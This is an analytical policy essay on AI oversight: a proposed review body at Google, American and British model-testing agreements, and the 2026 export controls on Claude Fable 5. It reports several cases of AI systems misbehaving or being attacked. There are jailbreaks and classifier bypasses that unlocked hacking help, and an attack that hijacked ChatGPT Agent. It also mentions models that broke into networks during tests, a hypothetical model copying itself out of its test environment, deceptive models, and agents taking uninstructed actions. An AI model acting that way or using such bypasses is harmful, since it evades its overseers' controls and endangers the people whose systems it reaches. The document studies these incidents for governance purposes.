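| A company lawyer attends, to make deliberations privileged | Plaintiffs using frank criticism in court | Employees and the public cannot check the reasoning. |
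| Near-unanimous findings go to the board | Executives ignoring a clear warning | The board spends time on cases but need not act. |
| Changes to the body require 30 days' notice to AI employees | Quiet abolition | Managers cannot quickly repair a bad design. |

Read literally, the recusal and voting rules can make it impossible to send a profiling case to the board. After an override, the body must vote again to maintain its finding, and it needs six of seven votes to send a profiling case to the board, or five for a weapons case. If both Cloud members recuse themselves, only five members can vote, which is too few for a profiling case even if they all agree. Setting the threshold as a share of the members who take part would fix this. Turner says he included the board mainly as a provision to give up in negotiations.

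Turner made the whole structure depend on the chief scientist, who appoints the members, because he was counting on Dean. In August, Dean left to found a company, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind and took on a chief scientist title (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Under Turner's succession rule, Dean's powers would have passed to the chair of the review body, whom Dean would have picked. This rule would stop a company from disabling the body by replacing one executive, but the chair would then both appoint the other members and rule on their findings.

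### One request from referral to decision

Suppose the Pentagon wants Google's Gemini model to search purchased phone-location records for "unusual patterns" around its bases in the United States. The draft contract calls this site planning. Standard 2 would allow a map of how many phones pass each gate, but a list of phones that keep returning at night would amount to profiling their owners.

If everyone accepted the label "site planning", Google could sign at once and the body would review the contract within 15 business days. But one of its researchers thinks Standard 2 may apply, so the body must review the contract before Google signs. The staff ask what the system will produce. The ten days for review start only when the body confirms that it has complete documents, and it defines "complete", so a slow answer from the Pentagon delays the deal.

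Once the papers arrive, a cleared member reads the classified part and gives the others an unclassified summary. One Cloud member withdraws because their team negotiated the contract, leaving six members. On the tenth day they still disagree about whether an unnamed phone counts as a person, so they extend the review. On the eighteenth day they vote four to two that the contract is non-compliant, because a phone's location at night usually reveals where its owner lives. They recommend that the system report only totals for each gate.

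The chief scientist learns of the finding within two business days and has two more to accept the risk or pass the case to the chief executive. She passes it on. The chief executive decides that base security justifies the search and explains this decision in writing, after which Google may sign. The body maintains its finding, again by four votes to two, which is not enough to involve the board.

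The next annual report records that the chief executive overrode the body once and that the body still disagrees, but it omits both sides' reasons. An engineer assigned to the project can ask for its status, learn that leadership overrode a finding under Standard 2, and refuse to keep working on the project. Managers may worry more about that right than about the report, at least when a project depends on a few specialists.

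### Classified use, privilege and delay

The body might not be able to see how the Pentagon actually used the model. Cleared members could read legal memoranda and system designs, which would show the intended use, but only monitoring would reveal a change. Google managers had reassured employees that the Pentagon would get "only API access", meaning it would send requests to the model without holding a copy. Turner replies that the requests probably go to servers inside the government's own network, with no connection back to Google. This is a guess, though Google does sell an isolated version of its cloud for secret work.

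If he is right, his framework would have obliged Google to refuse any targeting or surveillance work on that network. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the broader objection that companies are badly placed to police governments because contracts often bar them from retaining data. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to reject all classified work. Turner was among them, although he disagreed with the letter about which work Google should refuse.

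He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving after the government broke the terms would be harder. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law quoted in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, points out that a government contractor usually can't terminate for that reason. Google would need a right to terminate in the contract itself, because an internal company policy does not bind the Pentagon.

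Privilege is the weakest part of the design. Turner argues that Google could keep the body's records from plaintiffs and release them when they helped its defence. But American courts do not treat a discussion as privileged just because a lawyer was present, and a company that discloses part of a privileged record may have to disclose the rest on the same subject. A record of warnings that the chief executive overrode could then harm Google more than having no record. Even if courts upheld the privilege, employees would see only a count of overrides, so they could not tell a sensible override from a reckless one. Publishing a short summary of each dispute, without classified details, would give up some legal protection but make the report far more useful.

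A delay of at most four weeks, once the documents are complete, is also a small obstacle in a negotiation that lasts months. Turner says the framework is meant to add friction and let employees see what their leaders decide, not to prevent bad deals. This works only if leaders care what employees think. In 2018, staff protests led Google to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. In 2026, its leadership "dug in its heels" (Fortune, 2026) and signed on the day of the employees' letter. The agreement remains in place, though several employees have since resigned over it, including the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient.

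After failing to win DeepMind a semi-independent board, Hassabis came to object to such bodies more generally. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch" and preferred to rely on trust and on being involved in decisions. Turner agrees about boards but replies that an executive faces the same pressure, has a financial stake in the company, and decides without anyone recording it. A reader who commented on his essay added that it is important to notice when people lose nothing by displaying their principles. If the number of overrides were published, people would at least lose a little by abandoning them.

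The two standards also leave out deception by the model, a danger Turner himself describes. He thinks one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he expects a secured military data centre will by default have nobody trained to do this. A model that deceived its operators while planning supply routes would breach neither standard. The body reviews its methods every year and could recommend a change, but until the company adopted one, the body would have no finding to issue or override to report. Since the body only advises, the company could let it examine dangers outside the two standards at little risk to its business.

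## American and British agreements to test models

Turner's review body would have judged Google's contracts mainly from documents. Under a testing agreement, government scientists examine the model itself, often before its release. The agreement gives them access and information but leaves the response to any danger to be decided later. This suits unforeseen risks, because testers can look for a danger that nobody has described in advance. But if they find one, the government and the developer have to decide what to do when the developer may already have announced a launch date.

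### What the American testers get

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, study how to measure and reduce their risks, and suggest improvements. It planned to work closely with Britain's AISI on these suggestions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

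Access after release matters because some dangers appear only when the public starts using a model, for example when somebody connects it to software the developer never tried it with.

Testers also need permission to misuse the model. A developer's terms of service normally forbid jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The memoranda waive those terms for CAISI, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which testers can use to find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. But testers need the version on sale to learn how hard it would be for a criminal to get that help.

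CAISI can't employ a specialist in everything a model might turn out to be good at. In November 2024, it set up a standing body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The first members came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the areas they would cover, from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities, and ends the list with "and more". By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

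The taskforce's members can join CAISI's tests, and one of its goals is to pass findings to national security agencies. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories belonged to the taskforce from the start. If a model showed an unexpected ability to help enrich uranium, CAISI could consult the department's laboratories immediately instead of having to find a nuclear physicist with the right clearance in the weeks before a release.

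CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified settings. Testers need classified settings because some of their questions, such as those about nuclear weapons, would reveal secrets to anyone who read them. According to Tom's Hardware, all five major American developers had by then arranged to give CAISI early access to their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements by then, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributed the changes to the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research, and the 2026 announcement added that the agreements would help the government understand its position in international AI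 competition.

NIST's announcement did not explain how the agreements' flexibility works. It may let CAISI add a new kind of test without amending the text, which would be very useful if a model developed an unexpected ability. However, the same flexibility may make it just as easy for new officials to adapt the agreements to their own wishes.

### What happens after a finding

If CAISI discovered that an unreleased model could copy itself out of its test environment, CAISI would probably be free to investigate even if nobody had planned to test for this, because its memoranda cover capabilities and safety risks in general. It could then report the result to the developer in confidence and share it with other agencies through the taskforce.

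No published term lets CAISI delay a release, so the developer would decide what to do next. The published terms also don't require a developer to reply to a finding or to tell CAISI before the launch whether it has fixed the problem. Haven noted in 2024 that the announcement did not define which findings would call for action.

In July 2026, a White House official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Yet the administration had blocked two Anthropic models a month earlier, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An executive order in June and a testing framework in August set up a separate process for reviewing models. The White House kept the framework unpublished, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release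 AI model evaluation framework*. CAISI's findings might therefore lead to a delay, but the government would need authority from outside CAISI's agreements to impose one.

NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many different models CAISI tested, how long it had with each one, or how often a developer changed anything as a result. NIST gave no example of such a change.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's engineers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The engineers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless, but then found they could get past those defences by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks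 the agent itself. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

A checklist of known dangers might have missed this attack, because it combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness peculiar to AI agents. But the case is an easy test of a voluntary arrangement, because the repair was quick and OpenAI had a strong reason to protect its own customers. A finding that required six months of further training would be a much better test of whether developers act on findings when doing so is expensive.

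### The British memoranda

Britain's science ministry signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. Like the American agreements, they are not legally binding, but they also cover the use of AI in public services and the economy. AISI had access to some models by then. Haven reported that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept a 2023 pledge to share models with AISI, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had let AISI test anything before release.

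Google DeepMind's memorandum promises AISI priority access to frontier models in general instead of naming any, which makes sense because several generations of models will appear during its 36 months. But the word "priority" alone does not settle whether AISI should receive a model a month or a day before release, or whether it should come ahead of American testers.

AISI's separate research agreement with Google DeepMind is better suited to new topics, because a researcher who notices something odd in a model can raise it without waiting for a formal test. The work on monitoring a model's written reasoning could also reveal a danger that no test question was designed to find, because a model may write out a plan while working on something else.

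In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credited its access to "the trusted relationships AISI holds", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He did not present the access as a legal right, so it rests on relational contracts. Anthropic had just withheld a model from AISI when he wrote the letter.

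### Washington asks to go first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

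The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity, not from CAISI. The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a chance to repair their own systems. But Britain also has systems to repair, and it would have to wait for access.

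Anthropic had already left AISI out of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said at the launch that only a set of American organisations had the model. It added that it was working with the American government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story. It is not clear whether the White House had made its request by then, so Anthropic may have had other reasons for leaving AISI out.

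OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official's claim about a consistent policy, because American agencies may have tested Astra first. Politico described a request to wait for an American review, whereas the later Telegraph report described a request not to share models before release. These requests would differ in practice only if the American review ended early enough for AISI to run its own tests before the launch.

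The British government did not criticise the request. It said AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. De Zoete pointed out that no other organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1 either, but AISI had lost the early access that sets it apart from other foreign testers.

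Politico noted that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic in particular knew the possible consequences of displeasing the White House. A British memorandum that no court would enforce mattered little by comparison. The American government's own arrangements did not protect AISI either, even though NIST listed AISI in March among the organisations with which CAISI had memoranda.

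A binding British contract might not have helped much. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have insisted on an exception for requests from the company's own government, and without one Anthropic might have preferred to break the contract and pay damages. Britain could more realistically ask for a duty to tell AISI immediately when another government delays AISI's access to a model, and to hand over the model on the day the delay ends. AISI would then at least know that the model existed and that someone considered it sensitive.

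The Straits Times treats the reported withdrawal of the request in October as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work, but notes that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal lets AISI ask for models again, though it doesn't oblige any company to provide them.

The episode matters for unforeseen risks because a second team often notices what the first one missed. Suppose CAISI would miss a certain danger 40% of the time and AISI 30%. If they worked independently and with unrelated methods, both would miss it only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3). The benefit shrinks if they use the same tests, which is a good reason to let each team decide what to look for.

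### CAISI's independence

CAISI's trouble, unlike AISI's, came from its own country's government. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

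In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect, though CAISI continued testing models internally. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, adds that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement while they completed the order. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought a new group would repeat work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work.

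On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Commerce official said the commerce secretary had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

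The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. According to the story, which La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. It issued a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers, and continued American leadership.

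Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, thought the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy, and neglecting privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. If he is right, CAISI will probably look less often for dangers outside national security, however broadly its agreements are written.

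Others saw an advantage, since a testing unit close to the president might gain more prominence, money and influence over releases. Someone who reports to Cairncross can warn him of a dangerous model the same afternoon, and his office has already shown that it can change what companies do by making a request. An isolated unit in the Commerce Department might produce more trustworthy results, but they might not reach anyone with the power to act on them.

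None of these reports shows that anyone has changed a finding, and the Associated Press account of the new arrangement relies on former government employees. The removal of a director and the halt to publication are firmer evidence of political control. The halt also makes the critics' fear harder to test, because outside researchers can no longer compare CAISI's new assessments with their own results. If officials softened a confidential report, only people who had seen the original would know.

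The administration could involve CAISI's leaders in its decisions and still protect CAISI's test results. For example, it could let the scientists who ran a test sign the report, require anyone who overruled them to do so in a separate document, and send both to the relevant committees of Congress. Congress has already shown interest. In August it started asking why the public reports had stopped.

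### What testers can do without authority

Testers who cannot stop a release can still persuade a developer to fix a problem, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows. They also strengthen the agencies that do have powers. Among the members of the TRAINS Taskforce, the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model, and the Department of Homeland Security can warn power station operators about a new kind of attack. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, CAISI may have some real authority without formal authority, if decision-makers know less than it does and trust its advice.

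Knowing more than the developers do is expensive. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Haven wrote in 2024 that the salaries of leading AI researchers in private companies could approach $1 million. At that salary, CAISI's budget would pay for about ten researchers, with nothing left for computers. AISI can afford a much larger team, but it has less influence over American companies.

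Money would not solve every problem, because the methods for testing AI agents are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for checking how safely agents act. Older tests measured only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Testers would miss an agent that guessed a password along the way unless they read every step it took. That takes far longer, but it is also the most likely way to notice behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

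CAISI, which still publishes some guidance, can also help by giving companies and governments a common vocabulary. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten recommended practices for AI incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their definition of a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by its operator. Examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical equipment. The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

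This definition suits unforeseen risks because it depends on whether the agent departed from its instructions, not on the type of harm, so it would apply to an incident that nobody had imagined. A testing agreement could use it to trigger a duty to notify CAISI, and the duty could cover near misses so that the warning comes early. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, however, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the definition would not cover it. Nor would it cover a harmful task that the operator assigned. A notification duty would need separate wording for those cases.

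For now, the practices are voluntary, like the testing. A developer that dislikes a finding can ignore it, and can send the testers its next model later or not at all. This gives the testers a reason to phrase their criticism gently and keep it private, particularly if their agency's importance depends on seeing the newest models. Such caution is riskiest with unfamiliar dangers, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and readers can easily mistake a tactful report for a reassuring one.

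A modest addition to the agreements would require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing before it releases the model. The developer could still reject a finding, but it would have to give reasons the testers could check. If the reasons were poor, CAISI would have time to warn an agency with the power to act before the model was released.

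## The Claude Fable 5 controls and the review of models before release

CAISI's testing agreements did not set out what should happen when someone finds a weakness in a model and its seriousness is unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic and the American government had to work that out in under three weeks. The government acted first, using export law, and Anthropic then made several promises to get its models back on sale.

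### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend software. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

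Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would probably reach only harmless work. Before the launch, the American government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would find lesser tricks, but no known agreement settled how the government would respond if they did.

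Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found one of these tricks. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. CNN reported in Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the government believed the method gave Fable 5 users the abilities of Mythos. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reported that five other companies had found a workaround.

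At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

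### Evidence about the bypass

Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models could find the same flaws. After the dispute, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified every flaw in Amazon's report. It also reported that at least eight other models could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

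These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about whether the method could unlock Mythos' full abilities. Testing that would mean trying the method on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic states that the method exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe a test of that kind. The government does not seem to have published any evidence for its view.

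Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, SC Media reported. It had more than 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). A company that repairs software needs a model to find the flaws first, and a classifier cannot easily tell this work from an attacker's. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The signatories had a professional interest in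 getting the model back but were well qualified to judge whether finding such flaws was routine.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House called using one against an AI model "a significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

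Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military intelligence uses by people in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but his order covered nearly every foreigner. The other lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Both depend on whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. Commerce's best argument for treating access as an export is that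 a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat handing over the program as a release.

Lawfare was less critical of the government. It wrote that the controls, unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, had at least "a facially plausible legal framework". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never rule on whether they were lawful.

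Anthropic could have sued as well, but its models would probably have stayed offline during the case. It had also confidentially filed on 1 June to sell shares to the public, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A company in that position has a strong reason to settle quickly, even if it expects to win.

### What Anthropic gave in return

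Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

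By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which Commerce had found inadequate on 12 June.

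Anthropic also published four commitments. Some parts are specific enough for the government to check whether the company has kept them, and others are only promises to cooperate.

| Commitment | Fairly precise | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access | Testers receive the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them. | How early they receive them, and which models "materially advance" the frontier |
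| Fast sharing of weaknesses | Anthropic hands over new safeguards for testing, sends its threat reports before publishing them and joins a government clearinghouse for software flaws. | Which weaknesses are "significant", and how fast "quickly" is |
| Joint research | Anthropic sets up teams to work on shared government priorities. | How much computing power it provides, and for how long |
| Protocols for future releases | Anthropic contributes tests and tools to a voluntary industry standard. | What the protocols will require, and what happens if the two sides cannot agree on them |

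None of the commitments has a deadline or an amount. A promise of access "at least 21 days before release" would be much easier to check than a promise of "expanded early access". Anthropic also acknowledged that it was already doing some of the work on the list, so not all of the list is a new concession.

The commitment to share weaknesses covers jailbreaks and misuse, which both involve a person trying to get something out of the model. It doesn't clearly cover a model that causes harm by itself, like those that broke into other companies' networks during Anthropic's tests. The company could report such an incident under the commitment, but it could also argue that it doesn't have to because nobody misused the model.

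Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the agreement more briefly. In Spencer Fane's summary, Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Bloomberg's quotation of the first promise has "deter" instead of "detect". These are different promises, since a company can detect an attack without deterring it, but the full letter, which would settle the wording, does not seem to be public.

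No known term would let a court order Anthropic to keep these promises. The government can instead enforce them by reimposing the controls, which Lutnick reserved the right to do "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition means that Anthropic could face the controls again even if it kept every promise. The letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce therefore kept the residual control right. However, that right depends on Commerce's legal power to impose the controls, and a court might yet find that it never had that power.

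### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a much gentler process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models before release. Trump had abandoned an earlier draft with a 90-day review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed version allows up to 30 days.

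A developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking abilities with a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as power companies that need to repair their systems. The government helps choose these partners, who may get the model before the public does.

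This trigger is narrow, so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at deceiving its operators would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the process could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find them.

Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March, and on 28 February government testers find that it can shut down a regional power grid. The order gives the testers no right to delay the release. It provides no way to settle a dispute over the release and does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, so the decision stays with the developer. If the government and the developer disagree about whether the model is covered, the NSA director decides, but only within a process that the developer can leave. The order creates no rights that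 either side could enforce in court.

The government could still stop the release in this example by sending another letter like Lutnick's. The section on reviews does not authorise compulsory licensing, but another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The controls on Fable 5 were therefore compatible with the order's text but hard to reconcile with its emphasis on voluntary cooperation. A developer that knows the government can do this may treat a request from the reviewers as an instruction. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, at the government's request.

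### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Spencer Fane later wrote that the government had missed its deadline (*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026), but the official had said that it finished on time (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Outsiders could not confirm that the deadline had been met because the White House did not release the document.

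The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no indication of when the document might be published. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive", so at least one developer has used it. The framework does not appear to have been published since, so the public cannot know whether it contains a procedure for disputes, which the order lacks.

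There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published questions could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But these reasons do not apply to how long a review lasts, which official is in charge or how a developer can object.

### Acting first or agreeing first

The Fable 5 episode shows why a government might want an emergency power. Testers had reviewed the model before its release but missed Amazon's method. An agreement that covers only the weeks before a launch does not help when someone finds a problem three days after it. If the method had unlocked Mythos for every user, waiting even a week could have been disastrous.

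That argument is strongest for the first few days, while nobody knows what a bypass lets users do. Once the developer shows evidence that weaker models can do the same, the government should have to respond to it. Terms agreed beforehand could have allowed an immediate suspension that expired after, say, five days unless Commerce gave written reasons. They could also have required a milder measure. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent all software security requests there while leaving the rest of the service running. Some requests would have slipped through, since Amazon's method worked by getting past the safeguards, but millions of people who used Fable 5 for other things would have kept access.

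The controls were also hard to defend as equal treatment, because GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale. Commerce might answer that Fable 5 was more dangerous because a bypass could give users access to Mythos' abilities, but it would need evidence that the bypass did so. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, which made it harder to trust that officials would have treated another company the same way. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

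OpenAI objected to this role too. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. If the government picks a developer's customers, the developer may lose sales to a rival whose customers the government prefers, even if no one has found a difference in safety.

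The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would make favouritism harder. Mingyan Liu, who wrote it, objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, with government agencies keeping the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

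Published criteria would partly answer Altman's objection, because a hospital network could show that it qualified regardless of what officials thought of it. The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, so they would be a better check on technical errors than on political pressure. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. In an emergency, the government could act first and ask a centre to check the evidence over the following days.

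Predictability mattered to customers as well as developers. Spencer Fane points out that many service contracts give customers credits for short outages and let them terminate after very long ones, but don't cover an interruption like the 18-day suspension. These contracts were incomplete in the same way as the agreements between Anthropic and the government. On 3 August, a group of senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict a model, how a company could challenge a decision, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

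Anthropic is working on an answer to that last question with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, the two sides would have known what to test on 12 June, but their argument would have continued because they disagreed about the facts behind the first two scores. The companies drafting the scale will also be affected by its results, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for government action.

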